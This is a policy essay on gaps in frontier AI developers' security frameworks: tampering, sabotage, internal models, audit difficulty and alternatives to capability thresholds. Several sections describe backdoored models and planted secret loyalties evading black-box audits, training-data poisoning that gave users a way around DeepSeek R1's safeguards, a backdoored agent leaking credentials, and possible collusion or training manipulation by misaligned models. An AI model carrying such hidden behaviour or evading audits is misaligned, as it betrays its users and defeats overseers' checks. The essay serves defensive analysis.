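In April 2025, OpenAI moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company will deal with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

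All these measures apply only to people who use OpenAI's own service, so they would not restrain someone who had stolen the weights. When a developer moves a capability from the policy that sets security levels to its rules for customers, the security analysis no longer covers that capability, perhaps without anyone having decided that its theft would be harmless.

Other documents partly fill this gap. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework to show how its practices fit California's law and the EU code. That framework has risk tiers for harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation with a recommended security level. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has neither tiers nor a threshold for manipulation, although the company has tested a model's ability to run influence campaigns. Anthropic describes the policy as "not designed to be comprehensive" and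 leaves other concerns to its usage policy, its research on social effects and separate compliance documents. Of the three companies' best-known policies, only Google DeepMind's covers manipulation.

None of the three companies has a threshold for surveillance. If a security service intercepts a million messages a day and an analyst can read 500, it would need 2,000 analysts to read everything. A model could do the reading without any. But open-weight models can already translate and summarise text, so stealing a frontier model would add little to most surveillance. The missing threshold is therefore a serious omission from a policy on misuse, but less serious in a policy on theft. Theft matters more for codebreaking, because the stolen model may be the only source of a method for decrypting an archive.

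### Models altered to serve someone else

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) divides attacks on a model's integrity into sabotage, which makes the model worse at its work, and subversion, which makes it work for the attacker. A subverted model might have a general political bias, a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off), or a secret loyalty (a tendency to covertly advance somebody's interests in many situations). Sabotage and bias are fairly easy to detect because they show up in ordinary tests of performance and opinion, but a backdoor shows up only if the tester happens to use the trigger. Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the awareness and independence needed for the most sophisticated loyalties.

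At least one such attack has worked outside a laboratory. According to Banerjee and Aarne, in 2025 a single security researcher, known as Pliny the Liberator, placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The researcher did this without breaking into DeepSeek, and the text gave users a way around the model's safeguards.

A thief takes a model away and uses it elsewhere, but a tampered model does its damage where it already is, through the people who rely on it. In rough form:

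harm from tampering = tasks people give the model × share of tasks it corrupts × damage per corrupted task

None of these factors is a dangerous capability. In a hypothetical example, a developer has a new model that writes 10,000 code changes a week for its own researchers only, and an older one that writes two million a week for customers. If an attacker makes each model insert a security flaw into one change in 100,000, after 39 weeks the new model will have produced about four flaws and the older one 780. If open-weight models already match the older model, stealing it would gain an attacker almost nothing, so it would rank last by added harm from theft even though it ranks first for tampering.

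The 39 weeks match the delay in a fictional scenario by Banerjee and Aarne, in which Chinese intelligence corrupts a leading coding model and nobody notices for nine months. By then, banks and government agencies have to suspect every program they updated in that time. The scenario is set in 2028, but people already trust models with a lot of work. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey that found 64% of US federal employees use AI daily or several times a week.

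Small models can carry planted behaviour too. The security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in an open-weight model with seven billion weights, far too small to approach a frontier threshold. When the model was working as a coding agent and encountered the trigger, it handed over the project's credentials, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. This took no unusual ability because the model's owner had already given it access to passwords.

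### How well testers can find planted behaviour

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three open-weight models, the largest with 32 billion weights, to secretly favour one politician. If a user expressed extreme views that would help that politician, the model was meant to encourage the user to act on them, and otherwise to behave normally. The hidden behaviour appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it, and in at most 2.5% of similar conversations not meant to trigger it.

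The two researchers then tried to expose the loyalty with five questioning techniques. All 1,350 attempts on the three models that left out the politician's name failed, including those that drew on knowledge of the trigger. When the researchers used the name, the best technique succeeded in 17% of attempts on one model. An automated auditing tool also failed to tell the altered models reliably from normal ones. Even when it had both the name and the trigger, its scores did not consistently separate the altered model with seven billion weights from the original, and the smallest unaltered model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of audits.

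Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor rated random samples of 100 conversations and picked out planted examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, or about three per sample, though it was less precise than at higher concentrations. If an attacker planted only one example in every 10,000 conversations, a sample would have only a 1% chance of containing any, so the defender would have to screen the whole dataset.

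The experiment does not show that so few examples would be enough. Lamerton and Roger diluted the planted data by adding harmless conversations, while keeping the model's exposure to planted ones at roughly 48,000. A simple backdoor with a fixed trigger took fewer than 1,000. A hidden loyalty may therefore require more poisoned data than an attacker can easily add unnoticed, at least for models of this size.

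Microsoft and NVIDIA advise organisations to establish where a model came from before testing how it behaves. As Help Net Security explains, a cryptographic signature can confirm that a downloaded file matches the one its developer published. This protects well against someone who alters the file on its way to the user, but not against poisoned data, because the developer signs the model after training.

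### Tampering with research and tests

An intruder could also alter the research itself, including the records that every threshold depends on. For example, someone could change the program that grades a developer's tests for biological capability so that it marks some correct answers wrong. If the lower score puts the model below the threshold, the developer would give the weights weaker protection than they need, and they may be much easier to steal.

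Anthropic's policy warns that a misaligned model inside a company could manipulate the training of its successors and the evidence about their safety. The policy's industry recommendations for automated research call for protection against unauthorised changes by insiders, and for a strong argument that nobody has trained a model to have dangerous goals, on purpose or by accident. The recommendations for novel weapons mention modified weights as well as stolen ones.

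These passages count against the charge that thresholds ignore integrity, but most of the passages apply only after a model has crossed one of the highest thresholds. The threshold for misaligned systems comes closest to covering a less capable model, because it depends partly on how people use a system. Anthropic expects that it may eventually apply to systems in government. But a coding model that gave a foreign intelligence service access to a country's banks could do enormous damage without causing the global catastrophe that this threshold concerns.

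### Sabotage of data centres and training runs

Banerjee and Aarne consider availability well covered, because a company loses revenue and customers when its service goes down. That is true of ordinary breakdowns, but not necessarily of sabotage. If a company runs its service from two data centres that are each out of action 1% of the time, and they fail independently, it can expect both to be down together 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. That estimate no longer holds if a saboteur attacks both on the same night.

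Sabotage could appeal to a state that has little use for the weights. A state that is six months behind can halve the gap by gaining three months from a stolen model or by setting its rival back three months. Only the stolen model requires a large supply of computing power. A state that is unlikely to steal an automated researcher because it lacks computing power might therefore still sabotage one.

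Banerjee and Aarne doubt that states would currently invest heavily in making AI models worse, because they see no urgent race between the US and China yet and AI is not yet essential to weapons development. But they note that states have sabotaged military technology and critical infrastructure before, citing Stuxnet, malicious software that targeted a nuclear weapons programme, and Triton, which targeted industrial control systems. They find it plausible that AI will soon become central to developing weapons and to the weapons themselves, and they would then expect states to sabotage it. The same reasoning applies to attacks on data centres. Their judgement about the race looks less secure than it did in June, because Anthropic announced in November that it had met its threshold for automated research.

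Protecting availability can also conflict with preventing theft. Spare copies protect a company against losing the weights if one copy is destroyed, but each gives a thief another target. If every copy has an independent 2% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of losing at least one of four copies to theft that year is 7.8%.

The draft SL5 standard has a version of this conflict. It keeps each enclave that holds weights within a single facility, and transfers that exceed the limit on outgoing data must go on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may rule out training a model across several sites. The rule makes theft harder, but a saboteur would only have to attack one site if a company did all its training there.

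The draft still addresses this gap most directly, because availability is one of its three aims. Its construction rules also depend on whether a company wants to protect only against theft of weights and keys or against sabotage as well, a choice that is hard to reverse once the building is finished.

Safety policies understandably say little about availability. Destroying a data centre doesn't give anyone a weapon, and if the model inside was dangerous, losing it may briefly reduce risk. The case for including sabotage rests on how it could affect the balance of power between states and the services that depend on the model. Most capability thresholds do not try to measure these effects.

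### Internal models, unguarded versions and training copies

*Closing the AI Security Gap* lists several kinds of model that a company may never release. Some do internal work, such as monitoring other models, and some are helpful-only versions without safeguards. Researchers also train some models to misbehave so that they can study the behaviour. They give others additional training on biological data to find out how dangerous a model could become, which produces a more dangerous model than the one the company is assessing.

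During training, engineers also save copies of the model's weights at intervals, called checkpoints, so that they can resume after a failure. A late checkpoint may have nearly all the finished model's knowledge but none of its training to refuse harmful requests, which usually comes later. A developer that tests the finished model may have no separate record of what each checkpoint can do or who can read it.

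These assets need different protection. A helpful-only version is especially valuable to someone who gains access to the running model. It is worth only slightly more than the public version to someone who steals the weights, because they can usually remove the safeguards anyway. A new, more capable model is valuable to both. WPXI reported that Anthropic used unreleased Claude models for its latest codebreaking results, so anyone who looked for the danger only in its released products would have missed it.

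Limited release does not keep out all unauthorised users either. In April 2026, an unauthorised group reportedly used access that Anthropic had given a contractor to reach Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, this happened on the day Anthropic launched its programme to share the model with selected organisations.

Existing policies cover some of these models. For example, OpenAI's rule for Critical models also applies during development. The essay points out that this rule can miss internal versions that a company never evaluates, and versions that are riskier than a High model but don't clearly reach Critical.

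Anthropic has to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has already analysed. This is faster than its regular reports, but the rule does not cover weapons, so an internal version with extra biological training would not trigger it by being better at biology. The company's February 2026 Risk Report also appears to list models by family, so a version of Claude Opus 4.6 without safeguards would share an entry with the public one.

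The essay proposes "differential security", under which any internal model that poses more risk than the company's best public model would get stronger protection by default, enough to stop at least OC4 attackers. This default helps most before testing is finished. But the developer still has to decide which models are riskier, and a company that has not fully reached SL3 cannot meet an OC4 standard quickly.

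### How far protecting the weights goes

Defenders of the present policies can reply that strong protection of the weights makes a longer list of thresholds unnecessary. If a model is protected from theft because it might help with biological weapons, its codebreaking and persuasive abilities are protected too. This mostly answers the concern about missing capabilities, provided the model has crossed some other threshold. Anthropic says it will maintain its ASL-3 protections at the threshold for known weapons, so a Claude model that has reached that threshold should have them whether or not anyone is worried about its codebreaking ability.

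The reply is weaker for the other gaps because controls that stop a large file from leaving may not stop small secrets from getting out or bad data from getting in.

| Control | Theft of a codebreaking method | Planted behaviour | Sabotage of a training run | Theft of an internal model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on outgoing data | Little help, since the method is small | No help | No help | Strong, for copies behind the limit |
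| Only approved, signed code | Blocks some spying software | Blocks unapproved code but not poisoned data | Blocks some malicious software | Makes an intrusion harder |
| Isolated network | Keeps out remote intruders but not staff | Training data still comes in from outside | No help against a physical attack | Strong, for copies inside |
| Two people for critical operations | Little help, since one person can remember the method | Strong, if changes to data and tests count as critical | Helps against one insider | Helps against one insider |

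The SL5 draft's wider asset list covers several of the weak entries because it includes the inputs an attacker could poison, as well as the research and software behind a model. But the draft protects only models that pass capability thresholds "designated by the organization". A company could set a threshold that includes an older model because banks and government agencies depend on it, but the draft does not require this. A company using a threshold based on capability alone would have no reason to include that model.

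## Why thresholds are hard to apply as security requirements

A security requirement needs a trigger that people know about in time, wording that an auditor can check, and a binding duty. A fire code that requires sprinklers in every building taller than 18 metres has all three, because the architect knows from the drawings whether the rule will apply, an inspector can measure the height, and the owner cannot rewrite the rule. Capability thresholds have trouble with each of these, even for the capabilities they cover.

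### Protection takes longer to build than a model

Training produces usable weights before testing is finished, and some of the trained models are never released. In August 2026, Anthropic described a stronger, unreleased system called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company said it routinely trains and evaluates many exploratory versions that it does not intend to release.

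A threshold protects such a model only if the defences are ready when the weights are. In rough form:

time exposed = time needed to build the protection − warning time

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's move from being unable to rule out Critical to classifying Astra as Critical | 25 days |
| Introducing RAND's SL3 controls in stages | 6 to 12 months |
| Switching on SL5 once the groundwork exists | 6 months, as a goal |
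| Constructing the buildings and designing the chips for SL5 | Years |

The last two rows come from Thiergart and colleagues, who devoted the first version of their SL5 draft to the measures with the longest lead times. For example, the draft calls for AI chips that can keep the rest of the machine from reading their memory. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still rely on the computer's main processor for this, and commercial chipmakers do not plan for physical attacks. New security features take years to develop, so a company that wants them has to approach the chipmaker while the design can still change.

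The draft's goal is for companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Developers' own dates for automated AI research are no later than that. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, and a remark by Anthropic's chief executive that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation autonomously. Even if those years are counted from the draft's publication in March 2026, they end between March 2027 and March 2028. The SL5 Task Force, the group behind the draft, writes in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that on the present course companies will probably reach the thresholds for automated research before they reach SL5.

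This has arguably already happened for Anthropic, which announced on 10 November 2026, almost 14 months before the start of 2028, that it had met its threshold for automated research. Its policy recommends SL4 for that threshold, so comparing its security with SL5 overstates the shortfall, but Anthropic does not claim to have reached SL4 either.

If a secure site takes 30 months to build and the developer has six months' warning, its models are exposed for 24 months. If the site already exists and takes six months to activate, the same warning is enough. A capability threshold can therefore trigger the last six months of work, but something else has to trigger construction. The developer may then pay for a site it never needs, which is hard to justify to shareholders while competitors spend their money on computing power.

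Forecasts can give earlier warning than tests. *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards for models "forecasted to reach" the Critical level as well as for those that have reached it. But an auditor can repeat a test more easily than a forecast, so compliance with a rule based on forecasts is harder to check.

### How little a laboratory trial can settle

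Even a slow and careful test may not show whether a model has crossed a threshold. In a randomised trial published in 2026, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks in biology, some with AI models from mid-2025 and some with only the internet. Of those with a model, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

The models did not appear to help, but the trial was too small to rule out that they nearly double a novice's chance of success. If the groups were about equal in size, the percentages represent roughly four people in one and five in the other, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference extends up to a gain of about six percentage points. A trial would need about 430 people in each group, more than five times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 5% to 10%.

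A trial of this size could easily miss smaller effects that could matter. In the earlier example of groups trying to make a known weapon, a stolen model raised each group's chance of success by only two percentage points, but that still meant an expected 1,000 deaths a year.

Anthropic's models already passed most of the quick tests, which left the company in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity", so it supported a long laboratory trial of this kind. But it says that by the time a laboratory study finishes, stronger models are available. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached the company's threshold for known weapons, which a trial of models from mid-2025 can neither confirm nor refute.

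Until better evidence arrives, a security team can protect a model according to the largest effect the evidence still allows. A policy could require this by treating a threshold as crossed unless tests exclude, for instance, a gain of more than five percentage points. Under that rule, the threshold would count as crossed after the 2026 trial, which did not exclude a gain that large even though its central estimate was slightly negative. The rule would make precautionary findings like OpenAI's about Astra mandatory, but security teams would often end up protecting harmless models.

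The thief can also improve the model after the test. *Closing the AI Security Gap* distinguishes a model's actual risk, with its present safeguards, tools and training, from its potential risk once somebody changes them. Security requirements should depend on the potential risk. Testers can estimate it by training a copy of the model further on dangerous material, but a thief who keeps the weights for two years can use techniques invented after the tests.

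### Wording that an auditor can check

An auditor can establish whether an employee needs a colleague's approval to copy the weights. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons is much harder to audit, because it depends on whether a model can "significantly help" someone with a basic technical background to make a weapon. The policy gives no figure for what counts as significant, so auditors could disagree about the same result. If a model raised the success rate in a trial from 5% to 8%, one auditor might call three points a small change, and another might point out that there would be 60% more successes.

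Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI found this problem across the industry in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). In December 2025, they assessed 12 developers' policies against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. For each developer and criterion, they published a score, the passages it was based on, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

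Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 companies on each criterion would score 54%.

| Area | Median score | Score with the best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks, including security | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

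The scores are based on documents, so a company with good security but a vague policy would score badly. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assessed whether commitments were present, not their quality, and that scoring involves judgement. They think low scores may be natural in such a young field. The 54% figure is more informative than the individual totals because it comes from commitments that at least one competitor had already made. The low ceiling for risk analysis suggests that the whole industry still lacks good methods for it, while companies could improve their governance considerably by copying one another.

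Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Under the framework that Stelling and colleagues apply, a company would first set a risk tolerance, expressed as the probability and severity of harm. It would then pair a measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard for the defence. For example, it might require that if a model solves half of a set of hacking tasks, outside testers with an employee's login must fail in all ten attempts to extract its weights. Finally, the company would have to show why meeting the standard keeps the risk within the tolerance.

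If ten out of ten test attacks fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 26% per attempt, at 95% confidence, so even a passing result might leave too much risk. Capability thresholds also require judgement, even when they include a number. Anthropic's threshold for the pace of AI progress does, and METR's figure of 1.97 against a threshold of 2 still left room for disagreement. But a number makes the disagreement visible, and anyone can see if the company later changes it.

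### Rules the company can change

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last five months of that period. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust also receives the company's risk reports.

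Some revisions have made the policy stricter. According to Anthropic, the trust gained the power in April 2026 to request outside reviews of those reports and to approve the reviewers. The company also publishes a log of changes to the policy. Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had weakened their commitments without clear justification, and that without such a log outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weakening.

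A log does not stop a company from changing a rule just before following it becomes burdensome. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, argues that the bar for changing the rules should be much higher, especially when a company is responding to an event it can foresee. He thinks developers should accept some real disadvantages from rules they have come to consider unwise. Otherwise, outsiders can rely on a threshold only while the company agrees with it.

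When crossing a binding threshold means an expensive security programme or a pause, a company that judges its own models has a reason to conclude that they haven't crossed it. GovAI reports that this was one of the justifications for Anthropic's rewrite in February 2026. The rewrite makes it easier for the company to admit that a model is dangerous, but partly by requiring less of the company afterwards. Having someone else decide whether a model has crossed the threshold would address the same problem without weakening the requirements.

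Clauses about competitors weaken the requirements further. Anthropic's first policy allowed it to relax its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this to cover any rival that had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. GovAI calls this an escape clause that made every commitment conditional in principle. In the present policy, Anthropic instead promises a modest level of protection and will add more if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead. It also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better protections if the cost is comparable.

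This makes some sense for security, because guarding one copy achieves less if a thief can steal an equally good model elsewhere. In an example with invented figures, two companies have equally capable models, and a state tries to steal both in independent operations.

| Chance of theft from company A | Chance of theft from company B | Chance that the state gets at least one model |
|---|---|---|
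| 10% | 10% | 19% |
| 1% | 10% | 10.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 2% |
| 10% | 90% | 91% |
| 1% | 90% | 90.1% |

Company A's effort removes more than two fifths of the risk if its rival is as careful as A initially was, but almost none if the rival is careless. A competitor clause is therefore reasonable only when the rival's security is very poor, and A has little means of knowing that. The clause makes no sense for a company with the strongest model, because a thief who stole a weaker model elsewhere would not gain the same capability. If several companies have such clauses, each can also cite the others' low standards to justify its own.

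Outside enforcement is weak so far. Roughly once a year, Anthropic commissions a review of whether it has followed its main procedural commitments, but the review does not judge whether the resulting protection is adequate. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear, and the fine might be cheaper for a company that would otherwise have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on better security.

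### The security levels developers have reached

According to Daily Sabah, a Financial Times report on 4 December 2026 cited two people familiar with the matter and placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report. Rosen, the former White House official, thinks neither company has fully reached SL3 and said stronger protection would require isolated systems, tighter control of suppliers and less access for employees. Anthropic said it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that the problem required continued cooperation between companies and governments, Gupta reported.

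*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at broadly SL3, and Rosen and the unnamed sources give similar estimates. None of these is a published audit, and they may draw on some of the same information.

Anthropic's own account is consistent with them. Its second Risk Report, published in August 2026, has an appendix on the security of its model weights. According to a summary on the security blog rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), ASL-3 still does not cover sophisticated insiders or states with novel attacks. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer, including itself, can yet stop such attackers. It has good evidence about its own systems but presumably much less about its rivals'.

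A company can meet ASL-3 and still fall short of RAND's SL3, because SL3 is supposed to stop insiders. It can also have some SL4 measures without having reached SL3. Anthropic allows only approved programs to run and limits how fast data can leave. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes these measures as progress towards SL4, although SL4 requires hardware to enforce the data limit and Anthropic enforces it in the network.

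According to rud.is, the August report names ten controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and hourly re-authentication for staff with powerful cloud accounts. The public version withholds the caveats on six of them and does not identify which six. Anthropic has a good reason to hide weaknesses from attackers, but a reader cannot tell whether the caveats are minor exceptions or serious gaps, as an auditor with access to the full report could.

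The report also gives reasons to expect the task to become harder. Anthropic is adding computing power from several providers whose security varies, and models are improving faster than defences. As Anthropic makes it harder to misuse or distil its models through ordinary accounts, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

An auditor would have to check both that controls exist and that they work. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, but from then until April 2026, the filters that block dangerous biological requests did not run on any traffic from the outside contractors who rate its models' answers. The gap covered about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning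 misuse.

In a separate incident on the same platforms, a few contractors used a flaw to get a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Nobody took any weights. Both failures concerned access to running models, so they are only indirect evidence about weight security, but they show that a company can believe for months that it is meeting a standard when it is not.

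### The case for thresholds

The best argument for capability thresholds is that they direct limited money and attention to the models that could do the most damage. Few companies could isolate every experimental model from the internet and still do research. Anthropic says that its policy made safeguards a condition for training and launching models, which led a growing organisation to build them faster, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one. This is the company's own assessment, and nobody knows what it would have built without the policy. Still, vague thresholds led to actual controls, including those of ASL-3.

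Defenders of the present policies can also argue that a company should not promise what it cannot deliver alone. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can be strong enough for SL5. They are also unsure whether anyone can secure a long-distance link between data centres against the strongest states, even with several layers of encryption. Rosen thinks companies need classified threat assessments and specialised help from the US government. GovAI researchers disliked Anthropic's weaker commitments at first but concluded that honesty about these limits was better than promises the company would not keep.

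This is a good reason not to make SL5 a unilateral duty. It does not explain a shortfall at SL3, which RAND expects companies to introduce within a year. RAND published its detailed SL3 controls only in August 2026, so a company that started then would not have finished by December. But RAND defined the level in 2024, and meeting it does not require access to state secrets.

### Three alternatives

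Protection by default and compute triggers would replace the capability threshold as the trigger for security requirements. Government requirements would change who sets the rule, and could use any of these triggers.

| Approach | Known in time? | Can an auditor check it? | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Often only after the weights exist | With difficulty | Mostly as long as the company agrees |
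| Stronger protection by default | Yes, if it applies from the start of training | Partly: "riskier" still needs judgement | Only if the company keeps its promise |
| Compute triggers | Yes, before training begins | Yes, from records of training | If a law sets them |
| Government-set requirements | Depends on the trigger | If the rules are specific and inspectors have access | Yes, where the law applies |

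*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes differential security, in which a company would keep an inventory of all its internal models, including altered copies, and automatically sort them to find those riskier than its best public model. For each model, the company would consider what it can do, which internal systems it can reach, and what would happen if somebody stole it or tampered with it, or if it turned against the company. The essay warns that if AI does the sorting, the models might collude.

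The company can also start from the assumption that each new frontier model is dangerous, and relax the protection if tests show otherwise. That need not be wasteful. Imagine that extra protection during three months of testing costs $50 million and cuts the chance of theft by half a percentage point. If stealing a dangerous model would do $100 billion of harm, the protection is worth

0.005 × $100 billion = $500 million

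whenever the model turns out to be dangerous. It pays for itself if there is more than a 10% chance of that. These figures are invented, but they show why uncertainty about a model is often a reason to protect it during testing. The default does less for an older model in wide use, which would keep its ordinary protection.

*Compute triggers.* Training compute is the best of these triggers for timing, but any fixed line goes out of date as algorithms improve. If the computing power required keeps halving every eight months, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take a tenth as many in about 27 months:

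8 months × log₂(10) ≈ 27 months

By then, a company could build an equally dangerous model with 10^25 operations, far below the threshold in California's law. Lawmakers could lower the threshold, but the law would then also cover many models that are no more capable than those anyone can download. Developers also can't tell from a compute figure what a model can do or who would want it. The figure is more useful for deciding when to start preparing defences than for deciding how strong they should be.

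Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that AI companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". A common legal minimum would weaken the argument that security puts careful companies at a disadvantage, at least among companies under the same law. Anthropic wants independent bodies to judge developers' safety arguments, and it wants countries to harmonise their standards and spare small developers unnecessary work.

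The US government has shown little sign of imposing such a requirement. Anthropic said in February 2026 that federal policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* found no indication that the government would compel action. GovAI researchers think Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation if it believes competition prevents companies from acting alone.

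A legal requirement could also lock in the wrong measures. Rules that listed specific controls in 2024 might not have done enough about AI agents with access to company systems. Rules that required only "adequate" security would leave each company to decide what was adequate. A law could instead specify the attackers a company must be able to stop, let the company choose the controls, and require inspectors to test them. Officials would then need access to the systems that hold the weights, or to detailed descriptions of those systems' weaknesses. This would give spies more people and records to target, and would give a government that wanted the weights for itself a way to get them.
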